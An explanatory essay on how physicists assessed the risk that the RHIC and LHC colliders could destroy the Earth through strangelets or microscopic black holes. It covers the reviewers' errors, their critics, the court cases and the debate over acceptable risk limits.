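When a random event happens once on average, the chance that it does not happen at all is e^-1, or about 37%. So if RHIC had a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, and its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. A 95% confidence bound would be weaker, at about 3 in 10,000, because the Moon's chance of survival falls to 5% only when the average number of strangelets is three.

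Kent later guessed that the reviewers used the word "comfortable" because they had considered the case in which RHIC was almost certain to cause a disaster. The Moon's chance of surviving would then have been about e^-10,000. But nobody was suggesting that a disaster was almost certain, and a safety argument has to exclude small probabilities too. If the probability of disaster was one in 10,000, the Moon's chance of surviving would have been 37%.

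Kent also made an error. His figure of one in 5,000, which Johnson repeated in 2009, was twice the correct value. Kent corrected it in July 2015 after Johnson queried it. The error favoured Kent's side of the dispute, though a factor of two made no difference to his argument.

### Supernovae and "500 million years"

Dar and colleagues had also seen the weakness in the Moon argument. They estimated that the Moon's survival showed only that the risk from five years of running RHIC was below about one in a thousand. Even that limit would fail if strangelets always emerged nearly at rest relative to the center of mass of the two colliding nuclei. Such strangelets would move too fast to survive on the Moon, but at RHIC they would be slow enough to stop intact.

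The three physicists compared the collider to space, where two cosmic rays occasionally collide nearly head-on. A strangelet from such a collision would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas collapsed into a new star. It would then consume the star and release at least as much energy as a supernova. Astronomers observe no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and the physicists assumed that strangelets could be adding at most half as many again. From this they calculated that the risk was at most 2 in a billion for each year RHIC ran, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

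From this Dar and colleagues concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". They had in effect divided one by the yearly bound:

1 ÷ (2/1,000,000,000 per year) = 500,000,000 years

But if the true risk equalled the bound, RHIC would take this long, on average, to make one dangerous strangelet. By then the chance that it had made at least one would be 63%. They also claimed that RHIC could safely run for five million years even if strangelets consumed stars very slowly, but that claim fails for the same reason. Kent pointed out the mistake to them in January 2000.

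The Brookhaven reviewers misread the same result, describing it as "a factor of 10^8 below the value required for the safety of RHIC". Kent notes that a risk 10^8 times greater than the bound would be consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth within five years. In both papers, the physicists had mistaken the level of risk at which disaster becomes likely for the limit of safety. Neither mistake affected the bound itself.

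The CERN physicists were not obviously biased in Brookhaven's favour, because the two laboratories were rivals and, as Johnson observes, a delay at RHIC might have helped CERN. But CERN was planning a similar experiment, ALICE, at its own Large Hadron Collider, and a successful campaign against RHIC would have threatened that too. Dar and colleagues acknowledged that their safety margin was about 53,000 times smaller at ALICE's higher energy, and they recommended further work. With a similar number of collisions, the ten-year bound on the risk from ALICE would have been much weaker, at about one in 1,000.

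### What the reviewers changed

The supernova argument also had a gap. Wagner, whose letter had prompted the alarm, and Kent both corresponded with the reviewers about strangelets that eventually decay. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, would decay harmlessly in space but have time to stop and start growing at RHIC. This doesn't affect the Moon argument, but both arguments could fail if strangelets also emerged nearly at rest.

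Jaffe and colleagues called this combination "highly contrived" but accepted that it was possible. They had originally written that the evidence could "decisively rule out" a dangerous strangelet even on worst-case assumptions. In the revision, published in *Reviews of Modern Physics* in 2000, they conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. They also removed the references to a "comfortable margin" and a factor of 10^8, and declined to say what upper limit would be acceptable.

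The original main conclusion, quoted in Physics Today's *Experts dismiss doomsday scenarios for RHIC*, was that the disaster scenarios are "firmly excluded by existing empirical evidence", with theory mentioned next. In the revision, the reviewers put physical law first and the evidence second, and added that they did not consider the evidence central to their case. Later that year, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) described several more ways the bounds could fail, some of them new, but none affected the theoretical arguments.

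Kent thought the revision was an adequate scientific response but was troubled by what happened outside the journals. As he understood it, the government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original report, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again or to tell the press that the argument had changed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original by Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), dated 28 September. A later page, Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Black Holes at RHIC?*, repeats the reassurances that Jaffe and Marburger gave in 1999 without mentioning the revision.

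A second request for authorisation would probably have succeeded, since the reviewers still considered the collider safe, but officials would have been judging a different case. In the original, the reviewers said that cosmic rays alone gave "ample reassurance" against a catastrophe, which sounds like something anyone can check. To accept the revised case, officials would have had to trust theorists' judgement about an incompletely understood form of matter, so it mattered more who the theorists were and who had chosen them.

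### The case for the reviewers

Even in the original version, the reviewers wrote that theory by itself firmly excluded a dangerous strangelet, so they had never relied on the Moon alone. They corrected the mistakes an outsider found and thanked him by name in the published paper. Kent accepts that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three steps convincing.

Most physicists who looked at the question agreed there was no real danger. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, considered the fears unreasonable and saw better communication with the public as the remedy. He also disclosed that the Department of Energy had funded almost all of his research since he was a graduate student. This shows how hard it was to find an expert with no connection to the collider's owner, though it is no reason to think him wrong.

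The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, writing in *Nature* in 1999, were less willing to rely on theory. They wrote that the word "unlikely", however often people repeated it, "just isn't enough to assuage our fears of this total disaster". They were satisfied because they thought the cosmic-ray bounds provided the reassurance that theory could not, a claim Kent disputed. Glashow had written a paper on strange matter with De Rújula in 1984, so he was not entirely an outsider either.

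The reviewers were very probably right that RHIC was safe, but they were wrong about how much their numbers proved. Having four authors did not prevent the mistake. Kent, who found it, was a theoretical physicist from outside the committee, and Marburger had not chosen him. He still had a tie to the field, since he thanked CERN for financial support during the work. Outside critics had only a few months to respond between the report's publication and the first collisions in 2000, and nobody was obliged to answer them.

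### Upgrades and a call for a new review

In February 2014, Johnson and Michael Baram, a law professor at Boston University, wrote in the *International Business Times* that RHIC's risk should be assessed again. Brookhaven had by then upgraded the collider to produce collisions much faster than its designers had planned, and had begun to run it at much lower energies. Johnson and Baram wanted a commission that Congress had just created to examine the national laboratories to do the assessment.

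The first change weakens the old bounds, because they assumed about 200 billion collisions. Ten times as many would raise the revised figure from one in 100,000 back to one in 10,000. The effect of the lower energies is harder to judge. Jaffe and colleagues had written that a dangerous event, though still immeasurably improbable, was more likely at the energies of the older accelerators than at RHIC's full energy. By that reasoning, the new programme moved the collider towards the conditions that favour strangelets. But low-energy cosmic rays are also far more common, so the evidence from the Moon is much stronger at those energies.

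A new review might therefore have been as reassuring as the old one. Johnson and Baram still had a good argument for one, because the 1999 calculations no longer described the machine Brookhaven was running.

Brookhaven shut RHIC down in February 2026, after about 25 years of operation. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence for the disputed bound, because a collider with a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth would almost certainly have run that long without one too. The laboratory is reusing parts of the machine for its successor, the Electron-Ion Collider, which will collide electrons with protons and heavier nuclei instead of gold with gold.

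## CERN's safety reviews of the Large Hadron Collider

CERN published a safety study of a much more powerful collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), about three years after Brookhaven's began running. The LHC is a 27-kilometre ring under the border between Switzerland and France. CERN designed it to collide protons at 14 trillion electron volts, seven times the energy of its nearest rival, and it also collides lead nuclei for part of the time. Its reviewers argued that strangelets were even less likely at the LHC than at Brookhaven. Most of the dispute was about whether a microscopic black hole, a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape, could settle inside the Earth and grow.

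### Who wrote the reviews

The LHC Safety Study Group reported in 2003. In 2007 CERN's management set up a second body, the LHC Safety Assessment Group, to update that work. Its members, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), published *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They relied for black holes on a technical paper of about 90 pages by Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the council of member states that governs the laboratory, then checked both documents.

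| Document | Authors | Where they worked | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety study, 2003 | Blaizot, Iliopoulos, Madsen, Ross, Sonderegger, Specht | One of the six at CERN | CERN's director-general |
| Giddings and Mangano | Steven Giddings, Michelangelo Mangano | University of California, Santa Barbara; CERN | By Giddings's account, their own idea |
| Ellis and colleagues | John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Mangano, Igor Tkachev, Urs Wiedemann | Four at CERN; Tkachev at the Institute for Nuclear Research, Moscow | CERN's management |
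| Committee's check, 2008 | Braun-Munzinger, Cavalli-Sforza, 't Hooft, Webber, Zwirner | Outside CERN, according to CERN | Standing committee of CERN |

Johnson wrote that all five members of the 2008 group came from CERN's Theory Division, and that everyone who wrote the two main 2008 documents had a CERN affiliation. The title pages only partly support this. The first version of the group's report listed Tkachev at CERN, but a revision that September listed only his Moscow institute. The other document lists Giddings only at the University of California, Santa Barbara. CERN did not employ him while he was writing it, but in 2006 it had approved his application for a visiting post, which he held in 2009.

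Mangano's position is a clearer problem. He belonged to the group that relied on his paper, so the group could hardly act as an outside check on it.

None of these reviews was fully independent, although CERN's web page *Safety of the LHC* describes the 2003 panel as "independent" and the Scientific Policy Committee as "external". The 2003 panel had fewer insiders than the 2008 group, but CERN commissioned it and one member worked there. The committee's members may have worked elsewhere, but the committee's regular job was to advise on CERN's research programme, which by then was mostly the LHC.

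The committee received the two papers in May 2008 and approved them before the public first saw them in June. CERN planned to start the machine in September, so outside critics had less than three months to respond to the papers.

### From "too weak" to white dwarfs

In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers dismissed the risk of black holes after a rough calculation. They concluded that colliders were far too weak to make one and that a dangerous machine was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. They assumed that space has three dimensions. In 2001 two teams of theorists, one of which included Giddings, showed that if space has extra, hidden dimensions, gravity could become far stronger at very short distances. The LHC might then produce a black hole every second. The theorists did not mean this as a warning, since many physicists would have been delighted to see a black hole.

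The 2003 group accepted that the LHC might make black holes and argued that they would evaporate. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that pairs of particles form at a black hole's edge, and that when one falls in, the other can escape and carry energy away. Smaller black holes shrink faster, and one from the LHC should last around 10^-27 seconds. But nobody had observed this radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, a physicist whose earlier work had helped establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". When opponents of the LHC cited him, Unruh told the *New York Times* that they had missed his point, and that physics "would really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate.

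Giddings and Mangano also thought the case for evaporation was very strong, but they still examined whether a black hole that never evaporated could hurt anyone.

They began with cosmic rays. A proton from space with an energy of 10^17 electron volts hits a stationary proton as hard as two LHC protons hit each other. Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least that energy had struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC's two main detectors would each see about 10^17 collisions over their planned lifetime, so nature had already run the experiment this many times:

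3 × 10^22 ÷ (2 × 10^17) = 150,000

This comparison has the same flaw as the argument from the Moon, since a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving much faster than one made at the LHC. If the fast black hole had an electric charge, its speed would not matter much, because ordinary matter would stop it inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. A neutral one would fly straight through. The process that would strip a black hole of its charge depends on much the same quantum principles as evaporation, so it is odd to suppose that a black hole would lose its charge but not evaporate. Giddings and Mangano still assumed this so that their analysis would cover the case.

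They then calculated how quickly a neutral black hole would grow if it came to rest inside the Earth. At first it would be so much smaller than an atom that it would rarely absorb anything. Its later growth would depend on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to the familiar one. If this crossover distance is less than about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), the Sun would die before the black hole did any damage. If it is greater, the black hole might destroy the Earth before then. With one extra dimension, the shortest time they found for this was 300,000 years.

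For these faster cases, they turned to white dwarfs, the very dense remains of dead stars. A white dwarf can stop even a neutral black hole produced by a cosmic ray, and its dense matter would feed the black hole quickly. If the crossover distance were more than about 15 ångströms, black holes would destroy white dwarfs in much less than a billion years, but astronomers know that some have lasted at least that long. So stable black holes cannot exist if the distance is above 15 ångströms, and they grow too slowly to matter if it is below 200. Because the two ranges overlap, the argument covers every possible distance.

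At each step they tried to make the assumption least favourable to safety, with black holes growing as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the star. A suitable white dwarf had to be massive enough to stop a black hole, old enough to be informative, and weakly magnetic, since a strong magnetic field reduces the energy of incoming cosmic rays. They found eight that qualified. Neutron stars are even denser, but their magnetic fields are too strong for them to be sufficient evidence on their own.

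Mangano told a conference in Oxford that if dangerous black holes were possible, the chance of one such star surviving would be less than 10^-40. This figure measures how strongly the star's survival counts against the danger, provided the physics and the astronomy are right. Johnson discusses it as if it were the probability of a disaster, though he explains it correctly in a footnote.

### Abandoned or strengthened?

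According to Johnson, physicists repeatedly presented an argument as beyond doubt, quietly dropped it when theory changed, and were just as certain about its replacement. In his table of the three arguments, he marks those of 1999 and 2003 "Abandoned" and puts question marks for the fate of the 2008 argument.

This is fair about 1999. The assurance given then was meant to hold for the foreseeable future, but it lasted only two years because it depended on an assumption that nobody had thought to state. It may still turn out to be true, since there may be no extra dimensions. Ellis and colleagues repeated in 2008 that the LHC cannot make a black hole under Einstein's theory.

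This criticism is much less fair about the change from 2003 to 2008. In 2008, Ellis and colleagues still argued from evaporation, writing in their abstract that any black holes should decay "before they reach the detector walls". They added a separate reason to expect decay, which was that anything quarks can make by colliding should be able to break up into the same particles again. They used white dwarfs as a further argument in case both of these failed. The change is better read as the reviewers answering a new doubt with a stronger argument.

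The part of Johnson's complaint that still holds is about confidence. The 2003 group relied on evaporation alone and found no "conceivable risk". Five years later, the assessment group had much more evidence and found "no conceivable danger". If the earlier argument had justified that much confidence, there would have been little reason to develop the later one.

The wording also became stronger during 2008. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", the assessment group found the danger inconceivable, and the Scientific Policy Committee wrote of "proof" that excluded "any possibility" of danger. Johnson is right that the committee went too far, but he is wrong that Giddings and Mangano never relied on the survival of the Sun, which he faults the committee for citing. They relied on it for charged black holes.

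There are also signs that CERN had settled on its answer beforehand. In 2007 its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to call the probability zero, not very small. Ellis told *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", although he thought CERN owed people a demonstration of safety. He may only have meant that the cosmic-ray argument had answered the question long ago.

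Ellis also said that he had contacted the Cambridge astronomer Martin Rees, who had put the risk at no more than one in 50 million, and "extracted" a statement that Rees had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. Rees may well have meant it, but a laboratory that wanted an outsider's honest opinion would not normally seek it by extracting a statement.

### Four tests for a judge who is not a physicist

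Judges could not check the white-dwarf calculation, and if two experts disagreed about it, they would have little basis for choosing between them. Johnson therefore proposed four ways to examine the circumstances of an assessment.

He tests for **defective theory** by asking whether the underlying science is old and settled or new and changing. Ellis himself called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject", which counts against the LHC reviews. The white-dwarf argument does better on this test than the earlier arguments, because most of the growth it describes happens at scales where physicists have thoroughly tested the relevant laws.

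**Faulty work** covers ordinary mistakes in calculations, data or assumptions. Johnson found no actual mistake in the 2008 paper, but he found places where one could seriously weaken its argument. For five of the eight white dwarfs, the only measurements cited came from a single 2007 paper, written by people who could not have known it would be used to judge the safety of the planet. He also makes the general point that a tiny calculated risk is worth little if the chance that the calculation is wrong is much larger. Reviewers can miss even simple mistakes. In 2007 one of the LHC's own magnets burst during a test because of a basic imbalance of forces that the designers and four engineering reviews had overlooked.

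Johnson uses **credulity and neglect** to mean honest misjudgement, such as self-deception or the pull of a group that wants to agree. His evidence is mixed. Giddings and Mangano, the assessment group and the committee were under real pressure, because they all worked in the last months before the machine was due to start, when a doubtful answer would have been very expensive. Johnson also emphasizes a talk at CERN in which Ellis asked anyone who believed microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, and joked that he was holding a laser pointer. Johnson takes this as a message that dissent was unwelcome, but the joke is weak evidence of that.

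The test for **bias and influence** covers what the assessors stood to gain and who could put pressure on them. This is the test the reviews most clearly fail, because of their authors' ties to CERN.

Nearly any assessment by specialists in a small field would do badly on the last two tests, whether it was right or wrong. A poor result therefore gives a judge a reason to look harder, but it doesn't show that a machine is dangerous. Johnson did not claim that it did, and he was agnostic about stopping the LHC. His case for letting courts decide such questions did not depend on the danger being likely.

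### Rainer Plaga's challenge

The most serious public criticism of the white-dwarf argument came from Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who worked for the German government's information-security office and wrote in his own time. In August 2008 he posted *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*. He praised Giddings and Mangano's paper as excellent and did not predict a disaster, but he argued that a "residual catastrophic risk" remained.

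One of Plaga's arguments used a model that Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms had published in 2002, in which black holes evaporate much more slowly than Hawking's theory predicts. He calculated that such a black hole might grow quickly inside the Earth and release the energy of 12 megatons of TNT every second. It might not do the same inside a white dwarf, in which case the survival of the eight stars would not show that the Earth was safe.

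Plaga also questioned Giddings and Mangano's decision to consider only black holes at least three times the Planck scale, the scale at which known theories of space and time stop working. He thought this cut-off was sensible in ordinary research, because nobody can calculate what smaller black holes would do, but that in a safety assessment it left out the cases physicists understood least. Smaller black holes, he argued, might pass through a white dwarf without stopping. He suggested that CERN raise the LHC's energy in small steps instead of going straight to full power.

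Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). They argued that Plaga had applied a formula inconsistently. They also claimed that an equation in their original paper already excluded his scenario and that his premise was implausible, but gave each point only a sentence. They accused him of misquoting them because he had left out the word "or", though the omission if anything made their paper sound more careful. They did not answer the argument about small black holes.

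In a revised version of his paper, Plaga denied the inconsistency and corrected the quotation. As of November 2009, Johnson knew of no further reply. CERN states on its safety page that the two physicists have shown Plaga's conclusions to be inconsistent, but does not mention the argument they did not address.

Casadio and Harms, whose model Plaga had borrowed, gave a better answer to the first argument. In 2009 they and Sergio Fabi published a paper arguing that the scenario could not lead to catastrophic growth. They worked at universities in Bologna and Alabama, and they knew the model well. The argument about small black holes is harder to assess. It matters only if space has extra dimensions and black holes both lose their charge and fail to evaporate. That combination is unlikely, but the argument still deserved a reply because the 2008 paper was meant to cover cases that physicists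 thought very unlikely.

CERN handled a less careful critic differently. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist at Tübingen, had calculated that the world might end a little more than five years after the LHC's first full-energy collisions. CERN arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, to comment. Nicolai and a colleague found that Rössler had misunderstood general relativity and that his argument was "not self-consistent".

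### What happened in court

Opponents also sued. Walter Wagner, whose letter had started the Brookhaven alarm, filed a case in Hawaii with Luis Sancho. They argued that American law required the United States to prepare an environmental impact statement because it had helped pay for the LHC. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in 2008 because the American share in the project was too small to give her court jurisdiction. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but belonged in politics. Even if they had won, the ruling would only have paused the American contribution while officials wrote the statement.

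A Swiss court dismissed another suit because CERN has immunity there by treaty. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt, in a short email that gave no reasons. In Germany, plaintiffs who wanted their government to use its vote at CERN lost in the lower courts. They took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, where it was still pending in early 2009. By November 2009, when CERN was about to begin collisions, no court had heard evidence on whether the collider was safe.

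### Published, refereed and open to refutation

CERN's defenders can fairly say that the white-dwarf paper went through physics' own process for testing arguments. CERN points out that anonymous referees examined the paper for *Physical Review D*, a leading journal, which published it in August 2008. The American Physical Society, which publishes the journal, then commissioned a commentary from Michael Peskin of Stanford, who endorsed the paper's conclusions. Physics bodies in the United States, Britain and Germany backed the assessment group's report. A team in Frankfurt separately examined the possible fates of a black hole and found none that was both physically sensible and dangerous.

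The referees matter most here because the journal, rather than CERN, chose them. The endorsements carry less weight because many came from people in the same field. One statement of support on CERN's page carries the names of Frank Wilczek, who had co-written the Brookhaven review, and Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who had defended Brookhaven's collider in *Nature*.

Publication also let anyone attack the argument, and a physicist who found a fatal error in it would have become famous. This strong incentive weakens Johnson's claim that dissent could only harm a physicist's career. But few people had both the training and the time to work through the paper before September. Plaga did so in seven weeks, and received a reply to half of what he wrote. Referees decide whether a paper is sound enough to publish, and nobody asked them to judge whether this one was sound enough to rely on when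 an error could mean the loss of the Earth.

Weeks before the collider started, Ellis told colleagues that the best way to end the argument was to get the machine working. "Within a few weeks time, we will know that LSAG was right," he said, referring to the assessment group. An electrical fault then damaged 53 magnets and delayed the first collisions by more than a year. Even without the delay, a few weeks of operation would not have shown that the group was right, because a black hole of the kind it had considered would take at least hundreds of thousands of years to do noticeable harm.

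The LHC's safe operation is evidence against the faster scenarios. The release of 12 megatons per second that Plaga described would have been obvious, and more than ten years have passed since the LHC came close to full energy in 2015, about twice as long as in Rössler's scenario. CERN also reports that the first collisions of lead nuclei confirmed the main ingredients of the group's strangelet calculation, so that part of the review has passed a test. But if dangerous black holes are impossible, as nearly all physicists believe, the LHC would have run safely even with a careless review or no review, so its safe operation doesn't show that the review of black holes was careful.

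## How small must the risk be: Adrian Kent's limits on expected deaths

Neither Brookhaven nor CERN said in advance how small the risk of destroying the Earth would have to be for a collider to be safe to run. The Brookhaven reviewers declined to name an upper limit, and CERN's reviewers published no probability to compare with such a limit. Kent worked out three possible limits, each far stricter than the one before.

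Kent asked only whether the bounds from the Moon and from supernovae were reassuring by themselves, leaving aside the theoretical arguments against strangelets. His limits therefore show how strong a bound would have to be if the case for safety rested on it alone, not that either collider was dangerous.

### Less than one expected death

Kent began with an experiment that is certain to kill one person. Nobody would call that harm negligible, so a negligible risk of a larger disaster should come to well under one expected fatality. With six billion people alive, this means:

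probability × 6,000,000,000 < 1

The probability must then be below about 1.6 in 10 billion over the whole life of the experiment, and Kent wanted it to be far below that. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a larger population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, which lowers the limit to 1.2 in 10 billion. The table applies both populations to the bounds that physicists published for ten years of running Brookhaven's collider, RHIC.

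| Bound on the risk | Evidence | Expected deaths, 6 billion people | Expected deaths, 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 billion | Moon, iron at lower energy | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 2 in 100 million | Supernovae | 120 | 164 |
| 2 in 1 million | Moon, gold at lower energy | 12,000 | 16,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Moon, iron at RHIC's energy | 60,000 | 82,000 |

These death tolls are all maximums. Only the first bound meets the limit, and it depends on the least cautious assumptions about the Moon. Even then, 0.12 expected deaths is equivalent to a one-in-eight chance of killing one person, which Kent doubted was negligible.

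A risk can be acceptable without being negligible. To test this, Kent imagined that RHIC was certain to kill a fixed number of people and asked how many deaths the public would tolerate. He guessed that most people would say fewer than about ten. He thought it clear that no government would have authorised the collider if it was certain to kill 120. He is probably right about that, though he had no survey to support it.

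### Is it "absurd" to multiply?

Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN panel that produced the supernova bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. A risk of 2 in 100 million seems trivial for any one person, and Kent compared it to an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year.

Kent's case for multiplying rests on two premises. The first is risk aversion, meaning that a gamble is at least as bad as its average result. People who insure their houses behave this way, since they pay more in premiums than they expect to get back. The second is that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. If C(N) is the cost to society of N deaths, and p is the probability that they happen, then:

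cost of the risk ≥ p × C(N) ≥ p × N × C(1)

For the supernova bound, p × N is 120. Kent also assumes a slightly stronger version of the second premise, in which each further death counts for at least as much as the one before. He needs this to say that the risk is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people.

Some people would reject the second premise. In his study of RHIC, Posner valued a life at $50,000 because people ask for very little money to accept a very small risk. Economists who study the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs arrive at about $5 million. Johnson objects that a life does not lose value because the accident that ends it was improbable. People may be indifferent to small risks only because they misjudge small numbers. Johnson's objection supports Kent, because if every life has the same value, the number of people at risk must matter.

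Kent didn't really answer De Rújula. He recommended the remark to anyone inclined to trust the scientists institutions choose to argue for their experiments. More generously, De Rújula may have feared that people would take 120 as a forecast. Kent himself had said it was not one, but multiplying an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe by the population correctly gives an upper bound on expected deaths.

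The 120 expected deaths are partly an average over what physicists don't know, rather than over many runs of the same experiment. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, the Italian physicist Calogero (2001) separates two kinds of probability. One measures physicists' ignorance about nature, such as whether dangerous strangelets can exist. The other measures chance that would remain even for someone who knew all the laws of physics, such as whether a given collision would make a strangelet. If dangerous strangelets are impossible, a thousand colliders would kill nobody, but anyone who has to decide before the facts are known still needs an average of this kind.

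### The standard for nuclear waste

Kent took his second limit from Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, which published objectives for the disposal of solid radioactive waste in 1992. The yearly risk of serious harm to health had to stay below one in 100,000, and operators were to keep reducing it until it fell below one in a million. The board set a separate limit of one in a million a year for unlikely natural events that could cause serious harm. These figures applied to the people most exposed, usually between a few and a few hundred. A typical accident would have killed fewer than ten people.

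Kent summarised the policy as forbidding a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. That allows 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Spread over the world's population, the same allowance gives:

(1/1,000,000 × 5) ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 8 × 10^-16, or about 10^-15 a year

This limit on the risk is one in a million billion. The supernova bound of 2 in a billion per year is two million times too weak to meet it. Kent argued that accounting for risk aversion would make a consistent limit even stricter.

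Kent's calculation is sound, but the board's policy limited the risk to each exposed person, not the total number of deaths. A collider with a yearly risk of 2 in a billion would be 500 times below a limit of one in a million per person. Kent derived a limit on total deaths by assuming that the regulator would have been stricter if more people were exposed. The Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* similarly compares a 1-in-50-million bound on the collider risk with the risk that regulators aim for after cleaning up American toxic-waste sites, and notes that the collider endangers vastly more people. The larger number of people at risk is a good reason for a stricter limit, but it doesn't establish that the limit should be 10^-15.

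Kent also chose the lower of the board's two general figures. The firm limit of one in 100,000 would give an answer of 10^-14, which the published bounds would still fail to meet by a wide margin.

### Counting future lives

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. For his third limit, Kent supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, that about ten billion people are alive at any time, and that each lives for 100 years:

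10,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10^17 lives

That is ten million times the number of people alive at once. Dividing the second limit by ten million gives 10^-22 a year. Kent ignored the possibility that people will settle other planets, which would have made the number of future people larger.

He called this step controversial, and it is much weaker than the other two. He cited the radiation board's view that future people deserve at least as much protection as people now alive. But that rule is meant to keep old waste from poisoning people who will exist. It doesn't show that failing to bring someone into existence is an equal harm, and Kent himself asked whose loss it would be.

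Kent suggested a way for readers to test how much they value future generations. Suppose one disaster kills everybody, and another kills almost everybody but leaves the planet fit for life. Anyone who thinks the first is far worse must value future generations highly, because the immediate deaths are nearly the same. He conceded that people who see little difference would find the third limit unconvincing, and that nobody knew which view was more common.

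### What about the benefits?

Kent based his limits on expected deaths alone, without weighing the experiment's benefits. He agreed that criticism of this was partly fair, but answered that most people would refuse to let RHIC kill 120 people even after considering the physics it might discover. He also pointed out that benefits can only make a risk worth taking, not negligible, and the laboratories had never argued that the risk was worth taking.

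This works for the first limit but much less well for the others. Kent admitted that 10^-15 might be too strict, because the chance that basic research leads to a discovery that saves a great many lives could easily exceed 10^-15. Research could also lead to new dangers, so he thought it was hard to tell whether the net effect would be good or bad.

Posner tried to put the whole comparison in dollars. He valued RHIC's research at $2.1 billion over ten years and its costs at $1.7 billion. He priced human extinction at about $500 trillion after discounting, and assumed a risk of one in 10 million a year:

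$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (1/1,000,000 × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

On these figures, the collider was not worth running. But Posner said he had plucked the research benefit "out of the air". Johnson arbitrarily chose a slightly higher benefit and valued a life at $35,000 instead of $50,000, which gave RHIC a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

At the usual $5 million per life, the 120 deaths in Kent's claim would cost $600 million. That is more than Posner's $400 million surplus of benefits over costs, but less than the $1.3 billion surplus from Johnson's figures. So even if RHIC's risk equalled the supernova bound, one economist could defend running it and another could oppose it without either making an arithmetic mistake. Kent's reply depends on the moral judgement that a laboratory may not kill 120 bystanders for knowledge. Many people share that judgement, but cost-benefit analysis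 doesn't establish it.

### Would the limits stop everything?

A limit of 10^-15 might rule out much more than colliders. Calogero observed that every act, even breathing, has a nonzero chance of ending the world, so nobody can demand zero risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on AI risk, connects this worry with Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which someone wins any argument by threatening a harm so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to matter. The paper sets the objection aside for AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, but that answer doesn't work for colliders.

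Kent called the objection defeatist. Regulators already used limits of one in a million quite widely, and he thought it possible to push the risk from particular catastrophe mechanisms many orders of magnitude lower. RHIC's operators could have paid for more theoretical work and tested the new physics with a cautious series of experiments before running at full strength. If this delayed or prevented some interesting experiments, he thought scientists would have to accept it. If a strict policy proved impossible to apply consistently, society could reconsider it then.

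More research would probably have tightened the RHIC bounds. But they were up to a billion times weaker than the 10^-15 limit, and Kent didn't show how anyone could tighten them that much.

Kent also considered the objection that people value things besides survival, since they willingly take risks for pleasure. He answered that public policy needs a value nearly everyone shares, and that the wish not to be killed is the best candidate. He could have added that most of the people a collider might kill, unlike mountaineers, never chose to take the risk.

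### The asteroid test

Several people who helped to make policy at CERN and Brookhaven considered a more lenient standard, under which an artificial risk of extinction might be acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk. The best-measured natural threat was the impact of an asteroid about ten kilometres across, which astronomers gave a probability of about one in 100 million a year. Because some people might survive such an impact, Kent put the yearly risk of extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Under this "asteroid test", a man-made risk is therefore acceptable if it is below about one in a billion a year or, in a stricter version, far below that.

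A test set at one in a billion a year would allow six expected deaths a year among six billion people. The supernova bound of two in a billion a year was close to passing.

Kent rejected the argument that a collider's risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. People don't normally accept an avoidable danger because a larger unavoidable one exists. Nearly everyone alive will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by saying that those deaths were a small share of the total. He added that the asteroid risk isn't entirely unavoidable, because scientists were already studying ways to prevent an impact. If engineers learned to deflect asteroids, a collider that had been acceptable under this test would become unacceptable, even though the collider itself had not changed.

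Calogero used the asteroid figure more cautiously. He thought a man-made risk should be perhaps 10,000 times smaller than the natural one, which gave a limit of one in a trillion a year. Over ten years that is 0.06 expected deaths among six billion people, which meets Kent's first limit but is 1,000 times his second. Calogero meant this limit only for large projects, because small risks add up. If each of six billion people did something with a one-in-a-trillion yearly chance of ending the world, the combined chance would be about 0.6% a year, or 45% over a century.

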